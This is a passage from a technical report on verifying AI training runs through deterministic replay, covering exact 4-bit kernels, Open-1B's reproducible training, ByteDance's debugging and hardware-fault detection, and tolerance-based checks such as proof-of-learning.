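- y = (0.5, −0.25, 0.0625, 0.75), with a scale of 1/8. The unit is 1/16, so b = (8, −4, 1, 12).

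The whole-number products 96, −12, −6 and 12 add up to 90. The common unit is 1/2 × 1/16 = 1/32, so the result is 90/32 = 2.8125. The absolute values add up to T = 96 + 12 + 6 + 12 = 126, far below 2^24 = 16,777,216, so the GPU's answer is exact.

The test fails if we add a fifth number to each row, 6 × 2^20 in x and 0.5 in y. The number in x comes from another block with a much larger scale. The unit for x is still 1/2, so the new whole-number product is 12 × 2^20 × 8 = 100,663,296, which is more than 2^24.

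Here the order of addition changes the result. For numbers this large, the 32-bit format can represent only multiples of 8. If the GPU adds the four small products first, it gets 90, and adding the large one gives 100,663,386, which rounds to 100,663,384. If it starts with the large product and adds 96, −12, −6 and 12 one at a time, rounding after each addition, it ends at 100,663,376.

A failed test means only that the GPU's result might be wrong. The test fails mainly when scales within a row differ greatly. If all the blocks in each row share one scale, the largest possible whole-number product is 12 × 12 = 144, and sums of up to 116,000 products are certain to pass.

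#### Making the test cheap

Calculating T for every output would take as much work as the multiplication itself. CertiSum instead uses an upper limit on T that it can get from a few facts about each row. When it converts the row to 4 bits, it records the sum of the absolute values, the largest absolute value, and the sum of the squares. T can't be more than

- the sum for a times the largest value in b,
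- the largest value in a times the sum for b, or
- the square root of the two sums of squares multiplied together.

In the example with four numbers, these limits are 22 × 12 = 264, 12 × 25 = 300 and √(190 × 225) ≈ 207. All are above the true value of 126 but far below 2^24, so any one of them is enough. The work is the same for a row of four numbers as for a row of four thousand, and each row's record can be reused for every output that uses that row.

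If the smallest limit is too high, CertiSum calculates tighter limits from blocks of 32 numbers. If that fails, it calculates T itself by repeating the multiplication with every number made positive. If no test succeeds, it recalculates the output exactly by splitting the sum into shorter pieces that pass, using 64-bit numbers or, as a last resort, using integers many words long.

The same idea makes results independent of how the computation is split across GPUs (layout invariance). Each GPU keeps its partial sum as an exact whole number, and the program rounds only after combining them all. CertiSum groups numbers into 4-bit blocks by their position in the full table, so splitting the table differently doesn't change the scales. This works only if the table is cut at multiples of 32. In attention, CertiSum adds up the numerator and the denominator exactly and rounds once after dividing.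 It also replaces attention's running maximum with a fixed reference for each row.

#### What the experiments found

Rhyner and colleagues tested CertiSum on the same 200 steps of Qwen3-8B-Base training in which ordinary kernels had diverged between chip makers from the first step. They used one GPU and then four from each maker, AMD's MI350X and NVIDIA's GB200. The loss was bitwise identical at every step in every configuration, and so were the fingerprints of the training state and the final weights and optimizer values. This is the strongest published evidence that training can give identical results on different makers' chips, though the runs were short and the batches were small.

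None of those set-ups divided a sum between GPUs. Rhyner and colleagues tested splits that do, but only on AMD hardware, using the same layout changes that had made the ordinary 4-bit run diverge. With CertiSum, the run matched an uninterrupted single-GPU run for all 200 steps, through data, context and tensor parallelism. In theory, results should also match when the GPU maker and the split both change, but the experiments didn't combine a change of maker with splits that divide sums.

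CertiSum's guarantee depends on the matrix unit returning the exact sum whenever the 32-bit format can represent it. Some units line up several products and add them in one step, and if their internal adder is too narrow, they could lose digits even when the test passes. Rhyner and colleagues say that each kernel needs checking on each type of chip. Hawkeye's tests, or the software models of AMD's matrix units, could help with this.

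#### The overhead and its baseline

CertiSum lengthened a training step by 11.8 to 60.5 per cent on larger inputs and by 15.4 to 77.3 per cent on smaller ones, compared with the same 4-bit training program using ordinary, inexact matrix multiplication and attention. The measurements cover three models with 8 to 14 billion weights on one to four MI350X GPUs, so there are no timings for NVIDIA hardware or large clusters.

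Some of the overhead comes from work that skips the test. CertiSum sends attention and nearly all weight-gradient calculations straight to exact kernels, because the test rarely succeeds there. These kernels do 46 to 68 per cent of the matrix arithmetic in a step.

The timings also used web text. On computer code, CertiSum's steps took 16 to 22 per cent longer, while the times for inexact 4-bit training and BF16 training barely changed. A developer training on a lot of code should therefore expect a higher overhead than the one quoted.

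CertiSum was as fast as BF16 training or faster on the larger inputs because 4-bit arithmetic is faster. With tensor parallelism on smaller inputs, it took 1.05 to 1.36 times as long. Developers who already train in BF16 might lose no time by switching to exact 4-bit training, provided the 4-bit model is good enough. Those who already train in 4 bits would have the full overhead.

Other researchers have applied exact sums to running trained models. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) reports bit-identical outputs across different hardware, including for a large mixture-of-experts model, but it does not cover training.

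### How the methods compare

| Method | Kind of sameness | Precision | Largest test | Overhead and baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded rounding | Cross-hardware, on three NVIDIA GPUs | 64-bit, rounded to 32-bit | Fine-tuning of GPT-2, 117 million weights | 20 to 40% for the trainer over ordinary training, plus the logs |
| RepDL | Cross-hardware, as a design goal | 32-bit | Not reported | Not reported |
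| RepOps, 2025 | Cross-hardware, single GPU | 32-bit | Fine-tuning of Llama, 8 billion weights | 67 to 374% for training and fine-tuning over 32-bit PyTorch |
| RepOps, 2026 | Cross-hardware, including CPUs and Apple's chips | 8-bit integers and BF16 | Open-1B, 1.61 billion weights | 5.2 to 6.8 times the runtime of BF16 training |
| EasyScale | Layout invariance for data parallelism | Not reported | Not reported | Under 1% over non-deterministic training; 236% across GPU types |
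| ReproFuse | Cross-hardware for linear layers, on three NVIDIA generations | 16-bit weights, 32-bit arithmetic | Inference with 8 billion weights | 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast |
| Hawkeye | Cross-hardware for matrix multiplication, from NVIDIA GPU to CPU | Half precision, BF16, 8-bit | 4,096 × 4,096 matrices | Practically none for the developer; slow for the auditor |
| ReproBLAS | Same result in any order, on CPUs | 32-bit and 64-bit | Not reported | Estimated 1.2 to 1.6 times the runtime of ordinary sums |
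| CertiSum | Run-to-run, layout and cross-hardware | MXFP4 | 200 steps of Qwen3-8B-Base | 11.8 to 60.5% over inexact MXFP4 training, larger inputs |

CertiSum has the broadest guarantee and a moderate overhead, but it works only for MXFP4. Rhyner and colleagues expect the approach to extend to NVIDIA's 4-bit format and to a 6-bit relative of MXFP4, though each would need new limits and kernels. An 8-bit version would pass the test less often and so do more of the work exactly. Developers still train many models in BF16, and for those the options are to use a slower fixed order or to imitate the original GPU.

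Apart from Hawkeye, these methods only help with runs that used them from the start. An audit record must also include which method the run used, since exact and ordinary kernels produce different weights.

The code for recorded rounding, RepDL, ReproFuse and Hawkeye is public, so auditors can inspect it. RepOps is proprietary, although Gensyn offers a demonstration of the library and has released Open-1B's training code and audit program. Rhyner and colleagues do not appear to have published CertiSum's code. An auditor who can only run a closed library has to trust that it does the arithmetic as described. An independent version that produced the same bits would remove most of that concern, and anyone could write one if the library's owner published its exact order of operations and rounding rules.

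The most useful experiment would be to replay several training steps of a model with hundreds of billions of weights on another maker's chips, using far fewer GPUs than the original run. If an independent group did this with public code and got identical hashes, it would show that exact replay works for the models that matter most, and the step times would show how long it takes.

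## What deterministic training has cost and caught in real runs

Gensyn's training run for Open-1B took nearly seven times as long as it would have with ordinary software. ByteDance makes training repeatable on its own machines to find bugs and faulty chips, and reports almost no slowdown. Most of the difference probably comes from the kernels needed to get identical results on different hardware. Outside auditors often need those kernels, though developers looking for bugs can do without them.

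### How Open-1B keeps its data and sums in order

Open-1B's data arrive in the same order on any number of GPUs. Donaghy and colleagues take the data from four public collections: web pages, educational web text, computer code, and mathematics and science. One random generator picks which collection supplies the next document, another shuffles the files in each collection, and a third shuffles the documents in each file. The generators' seeds depend only on fixed facts about the run, such as its overall seed and the names of the collections.

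The program cuts the joined documents into windows of 4,097 tokens. The model reads the first 4,096 and learns to predict the last 4,096. A small record holds the position in the sequence, including the number of documents taken from each collection, the state of the first generator and any unfinished window. An auditor can use this record to rebuild the batches on any machine, and the developer can use it after a hardware failure to continue the run on a different number of GPUs without changing the data.

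Open-1B adds up gradients at three levels. Each GPU first adds the gradients from its own batches, one after another. Then the eight GPUs in a machine combine their totals. Open-1B doesn't use NCCL for this, because adding the same totals on a single device matched NCCL's result only to within about one part in 10^11. In Gensyn's replacement, the GPUs first exchange pieces of the gradient without doing any arithmetic, so that each GPU holds all eight versions of one slice. Each GPU then adds those versions in order of GPU number.

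Finally, the six machines combine their totals in pairs:

((m1 + m2) + (m3 + m4)) + (m5 + m6)

An auditor with one device calculates m1 to m6 one at a time. The audit program adds two blocks as soon as it has two of the same size, so it never needs more than three machine totals at once. It writes the totals it isn't using to disk.

Even dividing by six can give different results on a CPU and an NVIDIA GPU. The CPU rounds the true quotient, while NVIDIA's software multiplies by a rounded value of 1/6. With three significant digits, 2 ÷ 6 gives 0.333, but 2 × 0.167 gives 0.334. Open-1B avoids this difference by multiplying by the same stored constant on every device.

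At each step, every GPU hashes its data, gradients, weights and optimizer values. The hashes are meant for auditors, but Gensyn also used them to check its own restarts. Engineering problems split the run into seven segments. Each segment restarted from an earlier checkpoint and repeated some steps, so Gensyn could compare the new hashes with the old ones. This tested restarting on the original cluster, which is easier than replaying the cluster's work on one machine.

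The program also skipped ten updates after two batches produced unusually large gradients. Outsiders can replay those steps of the Open-1B run and check whether the gradients exceeded the limit, whereas in an ordinary run they would have to trust the developer's explanation.

### What exact training cost Gensyn

The run occupied six machines, each with eight NVIDIA H100 GPUs, for 29.5 days, with training active for 27.8. To measure the overhead, Donaghy and colleagues also implemented the same model, recipe and data order in ordinary PyTorch, using BF16 and PyTorch's compiler. The table shows how many times as long exact training took, calculated from each version's tokens per second.

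| Machines | Exact BF16 | Exact 8-bit | Exact 8-bit with hashing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 7.2 |
| 2 | 11.4 | 6.5 | 7.1 |
| 4 | 10.1 | 5.8 | 7.0 |
| 6 | 8.8 | 5.2 | 6.7 |

The 8-bit version is faster than exact BF16 because the GPU's matrix units can add whole numbers without rounding. Gensyn chose 8-bit training for this reason.

Without hashing, the slowdown shrinks as the number of machines grows, mainly because ordinary PyTorch becomes less efficient. The machines were connected by a slow network, and communication takes up more of a step when the computation is fast. On a faster network, the overhead with six machines would probably be closer to the overhead with one.

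Donaghy and colleagues estimate that reproducible training takes about five times as long as optimised PyTorch. This excludes hashing, which the released run did at every step. With hashing, training takes 6.7 times as long on six machines. At the speed of ordinary PyTorch, the cluster would have processed the 400 billion tokens in about four days.

A typical step in the main phase took 28 seconds, including about 6 for hashing and 2.6 for adding gradients between machines. Ordinary PyTorch would have taken a little over 4 seconds. If Gensyn eliminated the hashing and the sums between machines, a step would still take about 19 seconds, more than four times as long as PyTorch's, so the slow kernels are the main problem.

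Donaghy and colleagues think hashing has the most room for improvement. The program currently copies the training state from the GPU to the CPU to hash it, and they expect that hashing on the GPU would remove nearly all of the 6 seconds. The sums between machines could also get faster. In a separate test, the fixed-order sum took 1.13 times as long as NCCL's on two machines, 1.59 times on four and 3.54 times on six. The fixed-order sum sends the whole gradient at every stage, whereas NCCL's ring sends slices. It also needs extra stages when the number of machines isn't a power of two, which a cluster of four or eight machines would avoid.

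Eight-bit training also caused problems. In one attempt, the gradients grew steadily from around step 25,000 because the 8-bit attention code returned zero gradients for the queries. In another, the gradients in the first block grew to more than 1,000 after about 2,000 steps because the scales used to round weights to 8 bits had drifted. Gensyn now recalculates the scales from the weights at every step, which adds about 2 per cent to the step time. The standard remedy, stochastic rounding, would have required a reproducible random generator inside the optimizer.

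### A weaker model

Open-1B performs worse than OLMo 2 1B, an open model of similar size. In Donaghy and colleagues' comparison, its average score is 25.4, against 31.9 for OLMo. It scores 30.0 against 50.1 on trivia questions, but does better on a set of science questions, 36.2 against 26.1. Donaghy and colleagues attribute the gap to the amount of training. OLMo was trained on 4 trillion tokens, ten times as many as Open-1B, and Gensyn couldn't afford that much training with such slow kernels.

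The PyTorch version of Open-1B is a better test of how 8-bit arithmetic affected quality, because it used the same data in the same order. After 400 billion tokens, its loss was about 0.2 lower than Open-1B's final training loss of 2.60, so Open-1B gives the correct next token about 18 per cent less probability on average. Gensyn used fewer tokens and lower-precision numbers because its exact kernels were slow, but bit-exactness doesn't by itself make a model worse.

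A company that wants a competitive model would not accept these losses for an audit. Deterministic training on one type of hardware is much more attractive, and some companies already do it.

### Finding bugs by comparing two runs

ByteDance engineers often replay a suspicious run alongside a reference run that should do the same computation, such as one with an older kernel. Comparing losses can show that something is wrong, but it rarely shows where. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that finds the first operation where the two runs produce different bits.

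OpGuard first runs both programs briefly to find operations they share, such as a normalisation layer or an attention block. It then replays both runs and logs a fingerprint of the numbers going into and out of each of these operations. Because GPUs may finish operations in a different order, OpGuard has to line up the two logs before looking for the first mismatch.

The comparison works only if harmless differences are removed first. OpGuard fixes the random seeds, data order, kernel choices and order of sums across GPUs, and restores the full training state from the checkpoint. It doesn't control the timing of custom kernels, because Zhou and colleagues want it to expose bugs that make a kernel's result depend on which thread finishes first.

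One such bug affected a run on about a thousand GPUs, where a gradient-size alarm went off after more than 3,000 steps. Experienced engineers spent five days switching settings and replacing kernels without finding the cause. With OpGuard, engineers found it in about 15 minutes. It was a race condition that had been in PyTorch for seven years, in the kernel that calculates gradients for the embedding table, which holds a list of numbers for each token. Rare patterns of tokens caused the kernel to corrupt a few values, and the loss changed by only about 0.00001 at the first affected step.

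ByteDance tested OpGuard in production from August 2025 and introduced it more widely that November. More than 15 engineering teams use it on jobs with up to 512 processors. It has located the cause of all 20 production failures that engineers brought to it. For the 11 with reliable records, finding the cause took 4 hours to 14 days by hand and 5 to 30 minutes with OpGuard. The OpGuard times are the engineers' own estimates and cover only reading and confirming the result, not running the replays, so the total time saved is smaller.

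In its default mode, OpGuard makes a replay take 1.25 to 1.45 times as long as the same job without it. Checking every operation makes it take about 1.8 to 1.95 times as long. A third mode, which looks for faulty hardware during production runs, adds at most about 1 per cent to the running time because it checks only some of the data that GPUs send each other.

Exact comparison was important to these results. When Zhou and colleagues removed the determinism controls and ignored differences of up to 10^-5, OpGuard pinpointed only 10 of the 20 faults. With a tolerance of 10^-3, it pinpointed 7.

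An auditor couldn't simply reuse OpGuard's fingerprints. OpGuard combines all the numbers with XOR, which sets each bit of the result to 1 if an odd number of the inputs have a 1 there. XOR is fast, and the order of the inputs doesn't matter. But anyone can make a different set of numbers with the same fingerprint by flipping the same bit in two of them. The fingerprints are therefore good enough for catching accidents, but they can't be relied on to catch deliberate cheating. For that, an auditor would need a cryptographic hash like the one that takes Gensyn 6 seconds a step.

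### Chips that give wrong answers

Some of the faults OpGuard found were in the hardware. Silent data corruption is a hardware fault that gives a wrong result without an error message. Its causes include manufacturing defects, ageing circuits and radiation. Error-correcting codes in GPU memory repair or detect small errors in stored data, but they don't protect the calculations.

*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 18 incidents and 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours of training at ByteDance. That is roughly one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, or one every eight days on 10,000 GPUs. Other companies' figures are similar. According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), Meta blamed silent data corruption for six interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs, and Google estimated one incident every week or two while training Gemini.

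At ByteDance's rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have an incident about every 19 hours. Training Gensyn's Open-1B took only about 32,000 GPU-hours, so at that rate the run had roughly a one in sixty chance of an incident. It was therefore too small to show how well an audit works when hardware is faulty.

Lei and colleagues detected the faults with a system called AEGIS, which makes a cheap check during training and a thorough one later. The cheap check for matrix multiplication uses sums of rows. Take this product:

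- A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8).
- Their product C has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), which add up to 41 and 93.
- The rows of B add up to 11 and 15. Multiplying A by these two sums also gives 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93.

If a fault turns the 22 into 26, the first row of C adds up to 45 and no longer matches. The check takes little compute because it multiplies A by a single column instead of all of B. In BF16, ordinary rounding can also cause a mismatch. AEGIS reduces false alarms by using the higher precision in which matrix units keep their running totals. Training programs also do some calculations twice to save memory, and AEGIS compares fingerprints of the two results.

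When the lightweight check finds something suspicious, AEGIS waits until the GPU is idle, then repeats the calculation or compares the stored fingerprints. This works only if the calculation is deterministic. AEGIS added 0.86 per cent to training time on about 10,000 GPUs. After ByteDance deployed it, other methods found only one more incident, though that count excludes faults that every method missed.

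Faulty GPUs are hard to identify because they usually work correctly. Lei and colleagues ran a small training program 50 times on a GPU known to be faulty, and only one run gave a different loss. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 defective GPUs at ByteDance by replaying the work that had triggered an alert. Some gave a wrong result every time, others as rarely as once in 100 million replays. Only a quarter of the faults appeared in tests before deployment, and about 40 per cent appeared after around a year of use.

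Ordinary diagnostic tests miss many of these GPUs. Zheng and colleagues say that synthetic tests miss more than 60 per cent of them. Lei and colleagues say that chip makers' diagnostics catch about 70 per cent, though the two figures may refer to different tests. Zhou and colleagues found 21 faulty machines that had passed the chip makers' checks.

ByteDance's SDCHunter, built by Zheng and colleagues, searches for the faulty GPU by replaying the real workload. It divides the cluster into two halves that process the same data and compares hashes at the boundaries between groups of layers, adding 3 per cent to the running time. A mismatch shows which part of the cluster to remove, and training can resume within an hour. A more detailed replay then identifies the individual GPU. ByteDance has dealt with 40 incidents this way.

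Meta looks for faulty servers with deterministic runs on single machines. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) report in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* that numerical problems, including silent data corruption, caused 37 interruptions, 5.5 per cent of the total, in a job on 32,000 GPUs. Engineers traced them all to seven servers, although some investigations took days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of 2 trillion suddenly jumped by more than 10 million.

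Meta's tool runs the same short training program on many servers, with the same data and only deterministic kernels. To keep the kernels deterministic, Meta turns off its attention optimisations and stops cuDNN from tuning kernels. Every server should produce an identical checkpoint, so a server whose checkpoint differs from the rest is probably faulty. The deterministic kernels are slower, but that matters little because this is a test, not the production run.

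### Why developers might want determinism anyway

Companies therefore have their own reasons to make training repeatable. Zheng and colleagues report that deterministic training at ByteDance cut debugging time by 70 per cent and changed the time per step by less than 0.01 per cent. ByteDance measured its own system, and its ordinary production kernels may already include fast deterministic ones like those in DASH. Even so, that change is far smaller than Open-1B's factor of 6.7 and below the 2 per cent that NVIDIA reports for Megatron Core.

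Zhou and colleagues, several of whom also work at ByteDance, seem to disagree, since they call full determinism too expensive for production. But their goal is broader and requires every part of the software to repeat exactly, even on mixed generations of GPU and with changing drivers. They say Google came close with PaLM, a language model with up to 540 billion weights. Restarting PaLM from any checkpoint gave bitwise identical results, but Google had to control the whole hardware and software stack. Zhou and colleagues consider that level of control rare and fragile elsewhere.

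Determinism for debugging would give auditors only part of what they need. It helps with replays on matching hardware, but it gives developers no reason to pay for cross-hardware reproducibility or to keep cryptographic records. Engineers can also debug a run that wasn't fully deterministic, because OpGuard can compare a captured faulty run with a reference, but an audit by hash comparison needs the original run to be fully deterministic.

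Very large runs may also become harder to replay. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a failure occurs every 18 minutes on 100,000 GPUs. Their method divides the cluster into groups and lets the healthy groups continue training when one fails, which raises the share of time spent on useful training from 44 to 80 per cent. The amount of data in a step then depends on which groups were working, so an auditor could replay the step only if the developer had recorded which groups took part.

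### When an honest run fails a replay

Suppose a faulty GPU corrupts one gradient at step 5,000. The developer honestly hashes the resulting weights and continues training. An auditor who repeats step 5,000 on healthy hardware gets different weights, and the hashes don't match. Step 5,001 passes, as it would if the developer had tampered with step 5,000.

A developer who watches only the loss would miss some faults that an auditor's hash would catch. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) deliberately flipped bits during matrix multiplications while training small language models. In their experiment comparing kernels, the final weights always differed from those of a fault-free run, but the loss often stayed close to normal. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that errors in attention's queries and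 keys barely changed the loss at first but caused the most lasting damage among faults in the forward pass.

Researchers can measure this damage because they have a deterministic baseline. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) compared training on healthy machines with training on machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn from service. *Connecting the impact of silent data corruption with different training characteristics*, a study from Amazon, also used deterministic training on faulty hardware and found that the corruption did more damage to unstable runs. Limiting the size of each gradient value reduced the damage, but some runs still produced invalid numbers.

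A developer would find it difficult to prove that a mismatch was innocent. They could rerun the step on the original GPU, but an intermittent fault might not reappear. Zheng and colleagues estimate that if a GPU gives a wrong result once in 10,000 replays, finding the fault with ordinary reruns would take about as much computing as three complete training runs. Refereed delegation wouldn't help either, because the referee would recompute the first disputed operation and correctly find that the developer's record was wrong.

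The auditor's own GPU could also be at fault. That is easier to handle, because the auditor can repeat the step on a second machine before accusing anyone.

The developer's best protection is to catch faults during training. With a system like AEGIS, the developer could return to the last good checkpoint, repeat the affected steps on healthy GPUs and commit to the corrected record. Altenbernd and colleagues found that recomputing just the latest step was enough to limit the damage in their tests. The log should include the rollback, so that an auditor can see why some steps ran twice.

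Some faults will still get through, and an audit scheme needs a rule for them. It could accept a few unexplained mismatches, based on known fault rates and the size of the run. At ByteDance's rate, ten claimed faults would be unremarkable in a run of 20 million GPU-hours but very suspicious in one the size of Open-1B. However, someone could abuse this allowance by altering a few steps and blaming the hardware. The auditor should also ask for evidence from around the time of each claimed fault, such as an alert, a record that the GPU was withdrawn, or the result of a later test.

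A large developer could settle much of this by publishing step times for one production run with and without determinism on the same cluster, along with the number of replayed steps that didn't match. Tracing each mismatch to its cause, such as a faulty chip, would show how many an auditor should expect from an honest run.

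## Whether close agreement could replace exact agreement

A check that allows small differences would let the developer keep its ordinary kernels and the auditor use different GPUs. Whether such a check is good enough depends on how much results differ between honest runs, and on what a dishonest developer could do without exceeding that difference.

### Proof-of-learning

Many tolerance checks for training go back to the proof-of-learning scheme that Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021. The developer keeps a log of the weights from every k-th step, the batches used in between, and a signature of each batch. The signatures prevent the developer from substituting other data later. The developer encrypts the log for the auditor, signs it and publishes it with a timestamp, so that a thief can't copy the log and claim to have been first.

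The auditor first checks the starting weights, which must either come with their own proof or look like random draws from the distribution the developer named. The statistical test for randomness is sensitive enough that the weights of ResNet-20, a small image classifier, failed it after about seven training steps on average, when the model was still barely better than guessing.

The auditor then loads a checkpoint, repeats the next k steps with the logged data, and measures the distance between the result and the next logged checkpoint, treating the weights as coordinates. Suppose a model has only two weights, which are (0.20, 0.40) at the first checkpoint. The replay ends at (0.23, 0.44), and the next logged checkpoint is (0.2303, 0.4404). These two end points are 0.0005 apart, which is 1 per cent of the 0.05 that the weights moved during the replay.

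Jia and colleagues instead measure replay error relative to the distance between two models trained independently from scratch. The auditor's threshold has to exceed the largest error in an honest replay, but be smaller than this distance so that the auditor doesn't accept an unrelated model. When the researchers trained ResNet-20 on 50,000 small images, repeating a single step produced an error of about 0.1 per cent of this distance. Repeating all 78,000 steps produced an error of about 96 per cent of it, even though the starting weights and the order of the data were the same.

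The auditor therefore has to check short intervals. Jia and colleagues treat hardware noise as a separate random disturbance at every step, and show that uncertainty about the weights then grows in proportion to the number of steps. Saving a checkpoint after each pass through the data, every 390 steps, kept the reproduction error well below the yardstick.

They also tried PyTorch's deterministic settings of the time, which cut the miss over a whole ResNet-20 run to about 57 per cent but slowed training considerably and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. On the larger ResNet-50, the settings didn't reduce the miss at all. These results were a good argument for accepting close agreement in 2021, but the argument is weaker now that Xia and colleagues have replayed the fine-tuning of far larger models bit for bit on matching hardware.

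Many different checkpoints can lie within the threshold, because the distance reduces millions of differences to one number. According to *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021), proof-of-learning establishes only that the next checkpoint is plausible, not that the logged step produced it. Later security analyses weakened proof-of-learning's original guarantee that forging a record takes at least as much computation as honest training.

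### Whether a checkpoint fits its data

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud look for traces of the data in the checkpoint itself. For a piece of text d and a checkpoint W, they calculate

memorisation(d, W) = average loss on held-out text − loss on d,

where held-out text is text that the developer kept out of training. The score jumps just after the model trains on d and then fades. In a 124-million-weight GPT-2 model with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, the average score for each stretch of data was highest at the checkpoint immediately after it. The pattern also appeared in the Pythia models, and it was clearer in the larger ones.

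The score can also limit how much of the declared data the developer could have skipped. The auditor measures how much the score of each held-out text changed during the segment, and finds the level below which the lowest tenth fall. Text that the model trained on should rarely fall below that level, but about a tenth of any skipped text should. So if only 2 per cent of the declared text falls below it, the developer can have skipped at most a fifth. With a 1 per cent sample of the data, this test consistently separated honest segments from those with missing data. The smallest omission tested was 5 per cent.

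Choi and colleagues also tie the order of the data to its content. The developer hashes every document, combines the hashes with a number it chooses, and hashes the result to get the random seed for the starting weights and the data order. Changing one bit of one document produces an unrelated order. If the checkpoints fit the declared order much better than a random one, the developer is very unlikely to have found another dataset that would produce the same checkpoints through honest training.

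The memorisation test can't find undeclared text, because the auditor doesn't know what to look for. To detect such text, Choi and colleagues go back to repeating the segment. In experiments, they secretly added data to one segment, either 50 per cent more web text or 5 per cent of computer code, and both times the replay ended further from the recorded checkpoint than honest repeats did. An auditor would still have to pick the right segment. The memorisation signal also seems to weaken near the end of training, when the learning rate is low.

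### Setting the threshold

Both schemes need a threshold, and the usual way to set one is to repeat honest training and measure how much the results vary. *SciCheck*, a 2026 method that builds on proof-of-learning, has the auditor train a reference model and then repeat 50-step segments of that run. The auditor finds the largest difference between a repeat and the original, as a fraction of how far the weights moved during the segment, and multiplies it by ten to get the threshold.

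For two of the three small models in the tests, the method rejected no honest runs. The third, an image classifier, used GPU operations that weren't bit-reproducible, and its threshold varied from 0.05 to 0.84 between reference runs. A developer who does no training in a segment gets a miss of 1, so a threshold of 0.84 excludes very little. In one case the developer had computed only 35 of the 50 steps, but the segment passed because its miss of 0.58 was below the threshold of 0.65.

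The same check also wrongly rejected about 3 per cent of that classifier's honest runs. These false alarms disappeared in two further experiments with new reference runs, which suggests that one reference run is not enough. Even with only one, verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as training the model once, including the time for the reference run. None of the models had more than about 500,000 weights.

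Repeating a run on one machine can also make the spread look too small. In *Calibrating the Checksum* (2026), which concerns error thresholds for 16-bit matrix multiplication, all 44 test cases, including attention and a whole transformer block, gave bit-identical output every time on a T4 GPU. An auditor who based a threshold on these repeats would set it at zero and then reject honest results from a different GPU. The repeats have to include the types of hardware the audit will involve.

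*TTrace* (2025), a tool for finding errors in distributed training, can estimate the spread without a second type of machine. It runs a trusted program twice, once with the original input and once with random changes to the input about as small as the number format can represent, and uses the difference between the two outputs as the threshold. This difference shows how strongly the model amplifies small errors, but the method assumes that training is numerically stable.

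An auditor can also derive the threshold from the arithmetic, as in *DTX* (2026), the design of a chip for training. The chip adds numbers in pairs, then adds the pairs, and so on. If each number passes through d additions, the rounding error is at most about

d × u × (the sum of the absolute values),

where u is the largest relative error of one rounding, 2^-24 in the 32-bit format. With 4,096 numbers, d is 12. Adding the same numbers one after another would allow up to 4,095 roundings, so the limit would be about 340 times as loose. In *DTX* the tolerance applies only where the chip may reorder additions, and all other results have to match exactly. All 78,292 values checked with a tolerance in its training tests passed. A derived limit doesn't depend on a lucky reference run, but it describes the worst case, and real errors are usually much smaller.

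### Why one threshold isn't enough

Zhou and colleagues, who built OpGuard, point out that a difference of 10^-4 may be acceptable in a model's raw output scores but indicate a serious bug in the loss or a normalisation constant. Raising the tolerance reduces false alarms but can hide small systematic errors, such as a few missing rows in a gradient.

Number formats add to the difficulty because a typical training run uses several. The gap between neighbouring numbers is 65,536 times as wide in BF16 as in the 32-bit format, and the 4-bit formats are coarser still. Rhyner and colleagues compared AMD and NVIDIA GPUs and found that the losses typically differed by around 1 per cent, which suggests that a tolerance for ordinary 4-bit kernels would have to be very loose.

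The right threshold also changes during training. Under the rule of thumb from Jia and colleagues, it should equal a few average updates. But developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, which makes the updates smaller. If they shrink tenfold, a threshold that equals three updates at the start equals about thirty at the end. Measuring the error relative to how far the weights moved during the segment, as *SciCheck* does, corrects for this. It doesn't correct for differences between layers, because a single distance for the whole model can hide a large error in a small layer.

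Separate thresholds help only partly. *Beyond atol and rtol* (2026) tested 400 tuned tolerance settings, some with a separate value for each operation or output, on GPU kernels with planted faults. Settings that caught more faults tended to raise more false alarms on correct kernels, and some variants had false-alarm rates of 23 to 54 per cent. These were tests of software, but an auditor faces the same trade-off with higher stakes, since a false alarm would be an accusation of fraud.

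### The best case for tolerance

The most careful tolerance scheme so far, *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025), gives every operation its own thresholds. To set them, the researchers ran each model on four types of NVIDIA GPU with 50 sample inputs and compared the output of every operation across the GPUs. They recorded the whole distribution of the differences, so a result fails if it has either one large error or too many medium-sized ones. They then tripled every threshold for safety.

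A provider runs the model with ordinary kernels and publishes a commitment to the result. If a challenger gets a result outside the measured thresholds, the two parties narrow the disagreement to a single operation. A simple program then checks that operation against a mathematical error bound. If this check is inconclusive, a committee reruns the operation and votes using the measured thresholds.

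TAO added about 0.3 per cent to the running time of an 8-billion-weight model, far less than CertiSum or Open-1B's exact kernels add to training. It also raised no false disputes in tests with 1,000 honest inputs.

Yao and colleagues then looked for small changes to the intermediate results that would alter a model's prediction without exceeding the thresholds. None succeeded against the measured thresholds. Worst-case mathematical bounds were 100 to 1,000 times as loose for language models, and up to 59 per cent of attempts succeeded against them on BERT-large, an older language model. A tolerance check can evidently be hard to exploit if its thresholds are tight enough.

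But the tests covered only running finished models, in 32-bit arithmetic. The weights were public and fixed, and the attacker had one pass through the model to change one prediction. A dishonest developer would have thousands of training steps, each of which changes the weights that the next step starts from.

### Changes that fit inside the honest spread

Suppose an auditor replays each interval of training and accepts a result that differs from the developer's by up to 1 per cent of the distance the weights moved in that interval. Rounding errors have no consistent direction, so over 100 intervals they would largely cancel. But a developer who shifted the weights by the full 1 per cent in the same direction every time could move them by as much as one full interval of training does. Every interval would still pass, because each replay starts from the developer's recorded checkpoint.

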